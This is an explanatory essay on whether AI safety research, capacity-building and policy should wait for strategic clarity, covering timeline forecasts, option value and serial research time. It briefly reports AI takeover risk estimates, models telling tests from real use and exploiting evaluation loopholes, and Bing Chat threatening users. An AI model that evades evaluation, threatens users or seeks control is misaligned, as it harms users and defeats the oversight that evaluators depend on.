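# The costs of delaying AI safety action until strategy matures

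## What it means to delay AI safety action

AI safety is the research, institution-building and political work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The worst harm its practitioners have in mind is humans losing control to systems more capable than people. For most of the field's history no such systems existed or seemed near, and since the early 2000s its members have argued about whether to act on a danger they understood only roughly or to work out a strategy first.

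People who came to believe in the risk from AI could start work right away or first figure out which work was worth doing, and their options depended on the year. In 2005 they could have joined the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a small non-profit that intended to build a safe, self-improving AI itself. By 2014 there were a few more research groups to choose from. That year the philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, made a respectable argument that most research on specific risks should wait. By 2020 well-funded AI companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind, had safety teams they could join.

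Some critics now argue that the people who acted early did damage. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) charges that the activists who wanted to slow AI have only accelerated it. In the discussion of his retrospective, *What just happened?* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo says that the alignment community, which works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, has mostly pushed the world in the opposite direction from its plan. The reply is that waiting would have done damage too, though this damage is harder to see because it consists of things that never happened.

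Acting early, in this dispute, means starting safety research, training, institution-building or advocacy before there is strategic clarity. Strategic clarity means having enough agreement and evidence about which risks matter and which actions help to choose between actions with confidence. People sometimes have enough clarity to reject a plan long before they have enough to pick one. Wei Dai, who was arguing with the Singularity Institute about its plan in 2004, maintains in *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* (2025) that the arguments of the time were already good enough to show that the plan was bad, without any later evidence about how hard the technical problem is. Dai points out that a small team working fast and in secret has no reliable way to check its own proofs of safety. One person who replied said he would still want the plan carried out, given a real solution that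 had been checked many times.

### Delaying safety work and delaying AI

"Delay" here means delaying safety work. Whether to pause or slow AI development is a separate question, and people who agree on one may disagree on the other.

Many people have wanted to start safety research immediately without slowing AI down. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reviews the reasons the writer Scott Alexander collected for this position. One is that safety advocates would mostly slow AI in the United States, so less careful people elsewhere would get there first. Another is that criticising AI companies would mostly discourage the conscientious ones. Others want both more safety work and slower AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call for an industry-wide pause because companies are not on track to align the systems they are about to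 build. Dai once floated postponing both. He suggested investing in producing a generation of far more intelligent researchers, trying to hold back all significant AI efforts until they had grown up, and leaving them to build safe AI.

Delaying AI development and delaying safety work affect each other. Safety work must be ready by the time AI is powerful enough to cause the harm in question, and that date is unknown. Slowing AI development moves the date back, which makes a delay in safety work less damaging. But a pause in AI development achieves very little if safety researchers also wait.

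### Four kinds of early action

Acting early on AI safety can mean at least four different things, though much of the debate treats them as one. The case for waiting is stronger for some than for others.

Technical safety research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as intended and to notice when they do not. The typical risk of doing it early is aiming at the wrong kind of machine. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI researchers and theorists which approaches would contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs. Respondents could choose more than one. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, and artificial neural networks came fourth with 39.6%. Neural networks have been the basis of every leading system since, so a safety researcher who had spent ten years tailoring work to the experts' top choice would have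 been preparing for the wrong kind of system.

Capacity-building means training people, raising money, and building organisations and influence that can later be used for whatever proves most useful. A wrong guess about the technology hurts it much less, because a trained researcher or a solvent institute can switch to another subject. The danger is that people and money can also be used for purposes their sponsors never wanted.

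Warning governments and the public about very powerful AI also advertises it. In the discussion of Dai's post, one participant doubts that the Singularity Institute's plan to build AI did much to speed up the race towards powerful AI. He thinks the Institute's talks, introductions and publicity probably did, though they also helped to create the field of alignment. Dai made a similar distinction in 2004, when he opposed the plan to build AI but wanted more resources for highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI.

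The fourth kind is founding or joining AI companies in the hope of steering them. It is the hardest kind to undo once the company is large, and critics of early action mention it most often.

These differences matter when drawing a general lesson from a particular failure. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes, in a reply, Ngo's list of mistakes that the alignment community is likely to repeat. The list includes pressing the US government to take advanced AI more seriously, doing alignment research that closely resembles ordinary AI development, and trusting the company Anthropic too much. These complaints concern advocacy, research and companies, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others. None of them applies to a programme that trained graduate students in 2014.

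Waiting is also ambiguous, since people can wait idly or study strategy while they wait. Hardly anybody who counsels patience means the former, and Ord's 2014 essay lists the study of strategy among the things best done early. People who spend ten years studying what to do about AI will also have trained some students, set up an institute or two and got to know some officials, so they lose only part of what idle people lose. But they will not have tried methods on real systems, and some strategic questions may be answerable only through that experience.

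### What waiting is said to lose

Defenders of early action say that delay causes four losses. The first is serial research time. When each step of research needs the result of the step before, a late start loses years that hiring more people cannot recover. The second is time to build institutions and tools, because an institute or a verification tool that nobody has begun to build will not be usable when governments want it. The third is trained people, who take years to train and can teach others if they are trained early. The fourth is policy credibility, the readiness of officials and the public to believe a group's warnings and use its proposals, which is hard to gain quickly if AI arrives sooner than expected.

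A forgone benefit is good that an action would have done but that is lost because the action comes later or never. How much is lost depends on how far away the deadline is. Suppose a training programme takes six years to produce independent researchers. Delaying it by five years loses very little if the deadline is thirty years away, and may allow time to improve the curriculum. But if the deadline is eight years away, the same delay means the first cohort will finish too late.

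### How the expected date moved

In 2014, AI forecasts supported patience. Müller and Bostrom had asked respondents by what year there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040, or 2050 among the most-cited AI authors. Ord used these figures to estimate that most of the risk from AI was roughly 25 to 35 years away.

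The survey's sample was weaker than its influence suggests. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied. Of those, 72 had attended a conference for enthusiasts of human-level AI, and only 29 came from the list of most-cited authors. Respondents also gave a median of 2022 for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of human-level AI, a figure planners quoted less often. In 2014, taking the full range of answers seriously meant planning for human-level AI in eight years as well as in thirty.

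By 2020 the expected date had, if anything, moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares two surveys of machine-learning researchers. The 50% year was 2058 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2019 survey, which asked a new group. The definitions differ from Müller and Bostrom's, so the comparison with their survey is rough. Still, someone deciding in 2020 whether to wait could cite experts who put the event forty years away, further off than it had looked six years before.

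Then the estimates began to fall. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than a similar survey had a year before. The meaning of "short" and "long" timelines changed too, as the policy researcher Helen Toner has observed (cited in Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, March 2026). Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people with "short timelines" expected human-level AI in ten to twenty years and thought preparation should start because it might take that long. People with "long timelines" expected no sign of it for thirty years and thought work on controlling it was premature. Today "short timelines" means a few years, and many who defend long ones mean ten or twenty.

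Wiblin (2026) describes how expected dates became much earlier in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, but by the end of that year were later than they had been before the shift.

Later evidence suggests that the people who swung back were wrong about the pace. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd, whose own forecast was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, over a thousand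 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Todd also records that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. His scoring is therefore strong evidence that informed people have been underrating what AI systems can do, but weaker evidence about how soon those systems will change the world, which the deadline depends on.

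In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, helped to invent the technique of training AI models on human ratings, and recently joined OpenAI's board. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), by a takeover he meant a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers do not slow down.

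These are one expert's judgements, but he is unusually well placed to make them, and some others hold similar views. Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, all now expect that in 2027 AI will be good enough at AI research for a company to prefer it to the best human team, provided nobody deliberately slows things down. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of that happening before 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which polled a panel of experts in April and May, reported much later timelines. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition, which required AI to outperform nine in ten members of every profession at nearly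 all its non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Part of it is surely that the panel answered before the autumn's results. Even so, wording alone can't explain a gap of more than twenty years.

### Planning without a date

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises people to stop trying to settle who is right about when transformative AI will arrive. By transformative AI, he means roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years away to a hundred.

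He has two reasons for such a wide spread. The first is that well-informed people disagree, and anyone who gives a narrow estimate must assume that almost nobody on the other side sees the question more clearly than they do. The second is that the forecasters known for a single striking year have broad estimates when they give them in full. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters and a leading figure among those who expect short timelines, thought at the time that 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. But he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then, with a median of 2030 and a one-in-ten chance that it would come after 2050. A policymaker who heard only "four years" would have badly misunderstood him. Kokotajlo has since moved his estimate earlier, which weakens the example, but it weakens the argument less because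 the panel of experts has not made the same shift.

Ord compares using uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive as a reason to wait to a mayor hearing of a 20% chance that the volcano beside the town will erupt next year and carrying on as though it won't. He wants governments and academics to hedge more against an early date. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field, building an organisation, finishing a doctorate or training students. He gives the example of writing a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. He sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. With Christiano's odds, the reduction would be much larger.

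Ord also does not think that planners can wait until the timing becomes clear. He argues that the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only the bluntest responses will be left. But his argument is about timing, and the people who advised waiting were mostly unsure about what to do. Planners can learn, year by year, which risks are real and which methods work, even if they still do not know the date.

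## The case for waiting until the strategy is clearer

Anyone who wants to put off AI safety work until there is strategic clarity needs four things to be true:

1. Early work will probably aim at the wrong target.
2. Knowledge of the problem improves even while nobody acts on it.
3. Some early acts are irreversible.
4. Enough time will remain once the strategy is clear.

The case for waiting depends on all four premises. For example, if early work is usually wasted but later work would arrive after the deadline, early work is still the best option available.

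### Early work may aim at the wrong target

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good against threats to humanity's survival and long-term prospects. He imagined a researcher who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might then find that AI was never the biggest risk, that working on regulation would have been a better use of her time, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. She couldn't be blamed for not knowing this in advance, but she had left herself vulnerable to bad luck when she could have waited and known more.

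Ord calls the problem nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. So, other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it comes. The surveyed experts' preference for cognitive science shows that the problem was real.

But other things are not equal, and most of the essay discusses four reasons to start early. One is course setting, which means working out whether the whole effort is heading the right way. An early correction benefits all later work. Another is self-improvement, which covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a lower chance that an organisation collapses. People who get a degree early have longer to use it.

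Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Ord's mild example is investing money in the stock market, where it might grow enough to buy twice as much work in two or three decades. He gives recruitment as a stronger example, because an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later, at least until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. He warns that a movement may change its values or fall apart if it grows too fast.

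Ord uses "serial depth" to mean that some research has to be done in sequence. It is the only one of his four considerations that directly favours early research on specific risks, and the one he was least sure of.

He also guessed, without data, how large these effects were. He thought it quite plausible that, because of nearsightedness, specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later. He thought it equally plausible that early work on growth, or on finding a better direction, could produce ten times as much value.

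Ord therefore wanted people to spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and to leave most research on specific risks to the decades after that. He made exceptions for early technical research that might show whether a risk was credible, might win the subject enough academic respect to attract mainstream researchers, or would give donors and recruits something concrete to support. In a field as small as AI safety was in 2014, most technical papers probably served at least one of those purposes, so his argument counts against less of the early research than his "tenth" suggests.

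The essay's age is a bigger problem for the argument. Ord wrote it in 2014, when the danger looked decades away. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said he thought transformative AI was probably about a decade away. A threat ten years off is easier to see, and investments in growth have less time to produce results. Someone who accepted the whole essay should therefore have moved a lot of effort into direct work by now. Ord now defends slow projects for a different reason, which is that AI may come late.

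In 2026 a curator at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in AI safety use, recommended the 2014 essay again. The curator asked whether the community had allocated its resources correctly in the decade since, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and its own size and cohesion. One commenter thought the decade had been a marked success, but that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems. They also complained that successful efforts to grow the movement had several times lost people and energy to other things. Another commenter wanted more investment in growing the community. A third felt that people with short timelines dominated the discussion more than their arguments deserved.

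These comments show that the community can regret the decade for two incompatible reasons. Some of these readers think it built too little capacity. Critics such as Landau-Taylor think that what it built did harm, so building more of it sooner would not have addressed their objection. A few comments from people who chose to reply can't establish whether the allocation was right.

### Whether knowledge improves without action

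Carrick Flynn, who recruited researchers for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for patience in AI policy in 2017. He thought the important questions were so tangled and poorly defined that what he called "disentanglement" research had to come first. This research turns a vague question, such as what the arrival of advanced AI might look like, into questions that ordinary specialists can study. He thought few people could do it, and that the only good sign someone could was that they had done it before.

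Flynn believed most other policy work had to wait until those few made progress. He thought nobody knew whether patent and copyright law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a country should build a national AI laboratory, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He could name only three or four recommendations solid enough to give a government, including funding safety research and avoiding arms races. He urged everyone else to acquire skills and positions of influence so that they could act quickly when the answers came. Flynn has since labelled the essay "no longer endorsed".

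One reader objected at the time that many questions in AI strategy will never be answered with much certainty, so further research may not be worth doing. The reader added that people can learn from mistakes, and that it is better to make the reversible ones early, while their consequences are small. If that is right, some of the knowledge people are waiting for will come only after somebody has tried something.

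Evidence about AI doesn't reliably improve with time, either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that testing models before release had become harder over the previous year, as models became more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A regulator who waited through 2025 for better test results may therefore have ended up with less trustworthy ones. Developers also have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

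AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to arrive and hard to assess. This puts governments in what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

By 2025 researchers were arguing about how much evidence to demand. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took the milder position that "highly committal" policy in particular should meet a high standard of evidence.

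Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high bar for evidence can keep that evidence from ever appearing. Their example is Bing Chat, the Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so outside researchers could have waited years without learning more.

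Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents would produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

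Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and they object that five of Bommasani's group had undisclosed ties to companies. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't refute the group's argument. Their argument about costs is stronger, since filling in a registration form plainly costs a developer less than obeying a ban. But some of their fifteen measures require much more than a form, and they admit that risk assessments may be among the most burdensome. They point out that the largest developers have already promised to carry these out, but that doesn't reduce the burden on smaller ones.

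The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. By July 2025 Bommasani and nineteen co-authors were urging governments to act. They recommended testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring after release and legal protection for independent researchers. California, whose governor had vetoed SB 1047, now has a law that requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks policymakers to set up reporting systems that generate evidence from leading developers. The remaining dispute is mostly over bans and other binding limits, where much of the case for waiting still holds.

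### Some early acts are irreversible

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but cannot yet see what needs changing. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. The dilemma is a reason not to wait, because control gets harder, but also a reason not to act early, because regulators still know little about the harms they are trying to prevent. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct.

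*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the internet as its example of such path dependency. Initial technical decisions persisted there even as risks emerged, and the report concludes that early opportunities to make policy matter a great deal. But a badly designed early rule can be just as hard to change as a badly designed early protocol. Flynn made this point about lobbying, arguing that advocates who have recently persuaded a legislature to pass a law will struggle to get the opposite law passed, and that it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. The career guide *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation* similarly advises newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works before they push a specific proposal, because it is "easy to make things worse by accident". The plan that Wei Dai opposed is the extreme case,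 since it allowed no second try.

But waiting doesn't keep options open if other people's decisions close them. Flynn's critic, who claimed an inside view of policymaking, warned that if AI strategists stayed out, governments would still make AI policy, but with less thought. Others would also gain the reputations and contacts that come from being early, and would have more influence over later policy. China had just published a national AI strategy, and a Washington think tank was already hiring for an AI programme. The critic was confident that AI would not stay neglected for long, and was right. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and South Korea and California have also passed AI laws. Nobody can say how much better those laws would have been if more strategists had spoken up in 2017.

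### What waiting is worth

The option value of waiting is what someone gains by postponing a hard-to-reverse choice until they know more. Suppose a government is considering a strict licensing law for AI developers. Using invented numbers, say the law is worth +10 if it is the right measure and −8 if it is the wrong one, and the odds are even. Passing it now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1.

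If waiting would reveal whether the law is good, the government would avoid the loss of 8 by dropping a bad one. But it might lose the chance to pass a good one, since political attention may move elsewhere or dangerous AI may arrive first. If the probability that the chance stays open is *q*, waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 × *q*, or 5*q*, so it beats acting now whenever *q* is above 0.2.

That bar is low because the mistake does so much damage. If the government could quickly repeal a bad law and lose only 2, acting now would be worth 4, and waiting would be better only if *q* were above 0.8. Waiting therefore makes more sense for a licensing law than for a reporting rule or a training grant.

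The government can also prepare while it waits. If it waits idly and *q* is 0.4, waiting is worth 2. Suppose it instead spends 1 on reversible preparation, such as drafting the bill and training inspectors, and this raises *q* to 0.9. The total is then 5 × 0.9 − 1 = 3.5, which is more than the value of either acting now or waiting idly.

The example so far has favoured waiting by assuming that time settles the question completely. Suppose instead that waiting produces a verdict that is right three times in four. A government that acts only on a favourable verdict can expect 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 5.5 when it acts. Favourable verdicts come half the time, so waiting is worth 2.75*q*.

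| Choice | Value if waiting settles the question | Value if the verdict is right three times in four |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1 | 1 |
| Wait idly (*q* = 0.4) | 2 | 1.1 |
| Prepare at a cost of 1, then decide (*q* = 0.9) | 3.5 | about 1.5 |

With the weaker verdict, idle waiting is barely better than acting blind. If the government learned nothing by waiting, waiting would be worth only *q*, which is at most 1, the value of acting immediately. Formal models of when to spend on AI safety extend this kind of trade-off over many years.

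### Whether enough time will remain

People who plan to act once things become clear are relying on themselves, and on everyone whose help they need, to notice in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, argued in 2017 that they will not notice in time.

Yudkowsky began with a psychology experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires while smoke slowly entered the room. A student alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that people try not to seem panicky, see one another's calm faces, and conclude that all is well. In his view, a fire alarm works because everyone learns at once that they can leave without embarrassment, even though most alarms are false. He predicted that nothing short of a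 working artificial general intelligence (AGI) would serve as a fire alarm for AI.

Part of his case is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If you don't know how to build something, it feels distant whether it is fifty years off or two. The date also depends on what the most advanced group knows, so most experts, who know less, are poorly placed to predict it. They also judge by how hard the work is with today's tools, although better tools may make it easy within a few years.

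Some eminent AI researchers had been assuring a conference that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not perform within two years. After a silence, two hesitantly answered. One said no program would score 80 or 90% on a set of language puzzles called Winograd schemas. A few months later, a new result fell short of 80% but came much closer than expected.

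He also doubts that people who say "later" mean it. In MIRI's early days, donors who planned to give next year were often still planning to give next year when asked a year later. So he asks people who counsel waiting for a timetable. If astronomers saw an alien fleet due in thirty years, anyone who proposed waiting should be able to say what work should start and when. A person with no such schedule is procrastinating. The test is useful because it doesn't rule out sensible waiting. Ord could have passed it in 2014, since he had said which kinds of work belonged in which decades.

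Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 that she forcefully agreed with about half of this, but not with the part about alarms. Fire alarms don't overcome group paralysis even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the person surrounded by calm actors still stayed put. When people do leave, Grace thinks, it is often because the alarm woke them, the noise was unbearable or someone in authority told them to go.

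She thinks people usually respond to danger gradually. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, a second person sniffs, and a third gets up to look. Scientists and governments took precautions over the ozone layer and early genetic engineering in much this way, with no single moment that convinced everybody. She accepts that fear of looking foolish slows the process, and she wants people to correct for it, but she denies that the only choice is between acting now and never acting. Someone whose best guess is that there is nothing useful to do yet should not act merely because no alarm is coming.

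Yudkowsky and Grace have each been partly right. Informed forecasters still disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive, the sort of endless argument over warning signs that Yudkowsky expected. Yet governments have held summits, founded institutes and passed laws without a fire alarm, as Grace's account suggests they would. That helps the case for waiting only if public concern rises faster than AI's abilities, and Grace herself wrote that this process did not look obviously up to the challenge.

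She also observed that people can build alarms. Someone who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't look frightened, and the rule gives others an excuse to be careful later. Several AI companies have since written such rules, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls "if-then commitments": if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the developer must apply stated safeguards. In 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had reached such a level. The rules served as an alarm of sorts, prompting companies to act on ambiguous evidence. This was possible only because people had already chosen the thresholds and designed the tests. These commitments are mostly voluntary, though, with few outside checks, and companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

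## Research that has to be done in sequence

How long a late starter needs depends on how much work there is and on whether its steps must be done in order. If a safety team has to read 10,000 transcripts of an AI system's behaviour, twice as many readers will finish in about half the time. But if a researcher needs the answer to one question before she can pose the next, a second researcher may have to wait. Serial research time is the calendar time that such steps take, however many people are available. If safety research contains long sequences of these steps, lost serial time will be the hardest loss from delay to make up.

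### A thousand person-years

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, quantified the argument in 2022. He was criticising researchers who advance AI a little to study alignment on better systems, but his numbers apply equally to starting safety research late.

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year chunks that people work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought 1,800 people over ten years was more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 useful person-years. The other 100 person-years form four chunks that each take 25 years, no matter who works on them.

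Four people can work on the four long chunks at once. If 184 people start on the same day, then after five years they will have done all the parallel work and 20 person-years of the serial work, or 920 of the 1,000 person-years in total. The project will be 92% complete by effort but will still need another 20 years. Hiring another thousand researchers would not shorten that time, because only four people would have useful work to do.

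If AGI is 26 years away and the research takes 25 years in sequence, a group that starts today would finish with a year to spare, but one that starts two years from now would finish a year too late. Soares made the same point about bringing AGI forward by two years, which he called "a death sentence" even if the world got all 900 years of parallel research in exchange.

The conclusion depends on the 25-year figure, which Soares supported with analogies rather than measurements. He thought Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each required someone to retreat for "a handful of years" and rework the concepts. He also thought that technical fields often grow up around subtly bad concepts, which only a new generation can replace. If alignment needs three such replacements, even 25 years seemed fast to him. But these examples suggest different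 timescales, since a handful of years is much shorter than a generation.

If the total stays at 1,000 person-years but the last 100 are divided into 25 four-year chunks, the five-year chunks take longest, so a team of 205 could finish everything in five years. The team could wait 21 years to start and still meet the same deadline.

| Longest serial chain | Earliest finish | Latest start for a deadline 26 years away | Deadlines that only a five-year delay would make the team miss |
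|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 25 years | 1 year from now | 25 to 30 years away |
| 10 years | 10 years | 16 years from now | 10 to 15 years away |
| 4 years | 5 years | 21 years from now | 5 to 10 years away |

As the last column shows, a delay does harm only when research started early would meet the deadline and research started late would miss it. If a chain of research takes 25 years and the deadline is ten years away, both miss it and the delay does no harm. Someone who believes in very long chains and short timelines therefore has little reason to hurry that research, and more reason to abandon it or try to slow AI down. For anyone who expects dangerous AI within ten years, the delays that matter are in research that takes a few years from first step to last.

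A 25-year chain of research begun in 2005 would end in 2030, well before Ord's median date for transformative AI, 2038, while one begun in 2014 would end in 2039, just too late. On Soares's numbers, then, the earliest years were the most valuable, though hardly anyone at the time could say what the first step should be.

One reader of his argument objected that all his examples came from theory, which is unusually sequential, and that engineers can work in parallel, as the pace of technology in wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle. Another reader questioned whether alignment needs a complete theory. A rough craft might be enough if it kept each generation of AI systems safe enough to help align the next. The work would then be a series of short steps, and researchers could not begin a step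 until the systems it concerned existed. This possibility weakens the case for an early start more than a shorter estimate does, because some of the waiting would be unavoidable.

### Whether researchers stack

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers doesn't get the job done in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each newcomer with a promising vision pursues a new direction. Paul Christiano's research did not speed up Yudkowsky's, and adding more leading researchers did not speed up either. Assistants and good support might double one leader's pace. Soares had tried several ways of getting people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction, but none worked. If every path took 30 years to reach a solution, the world would have to wait 30 years from when the first person started,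 however many others joined later.

Soares conceded that real paths differ in length, but this matters more than he allowed. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, built a mathematical model for the US Air Force based on the idea that running competing projects in parallel can be the most efficient approach while the work is still at an early, cheap stage. Suppose each research path has a 10% chance of reaching a solution within ten years, independently of the others. One researcher then has a 10% chance of success, but ten researchers on ten paths have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and twenty have an 88% chance. Adding researchers can therefore make up for a good deal of time, even if they never help one another. The calculation breaks down if every path meets the same obstacle. Soares feared something similar, because he thought the paths that work might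 be visible only to people who had grown up with the first generation's failures.

Researchers may also have failed to stack because there were so few of them. One person with experience of academia guessed that the odds of two competent researchers seeing a new problem alike, and getting on well enough to make each other more productive, are between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. Ten researchers make only 45 pairs, so they would be lucky to include one good match. A hundred make 4,950 pairs, which would include about 5 to 25 good matches. These odds are only a guess, but at any similar odds stacking becomes common as a field grows, so starting the field later also delays stacking.

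### Whether automated researchers can make up lost years

Some people expect AI to catch up on delayed research, since a company that can run a million AI researchers might do a decade of human work in a few weeks. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, gives reasons for caution in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

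Economists' standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell objects that two teams doing the same work produce only one useful result, since a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. He calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology", such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or parallelization technology. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

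He sees two such limits in AI research. First, some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them, whereas faster chips would. Second, a million researchers are useful only if they can come up with different plans and learn from each other's results.

What happens once AI can do AI research therefore depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

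- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the conventional models hold and progress can accelerate explosively.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

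Trammell is writing about technological progress generally, but the limits apply to safety research too. In the first case, safety researchers who started late could recover lost years by buying computing power, but AI capabilities would also advance quickly this way, which might leave the researchers only months to catch up. In the last case, additional automated safety researchers would soon run out of useful work, but so would the developers' automated researchers, and the deadline would approach less suddenly. Starting late does the most harm if safety research is more sequential than capabilities research. Soares believes it is, but nobody has measured the difference.

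Trammell also expects automation to help in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers. Automated researchers can start work with identical knowledge and share their code and records without years of training. Their judgement may improve much faster than a person's. They are currently much less varied in outlook than a human team, but a company might eventually make them more varied. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

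If an AI system can work through a theoretical argument ten times as fast as a person, a 25-year chain of pure thought takes two and a half years. Soares measured his chains in human years, which is a serious weakness in his model as a guide to the present. He also drew his examples of slow work from deep mathematics and physics, and AI has now solved a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize stature. But nobody can check a new way of thinking about alignment as reliably as mathematicians can check a proof. Steps that need experiments will also speed up less than steps that need only thought. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a minimum time for producing each new generation of AI as particularly likely. Safety research that has to test its methods on every generation could go no faster.

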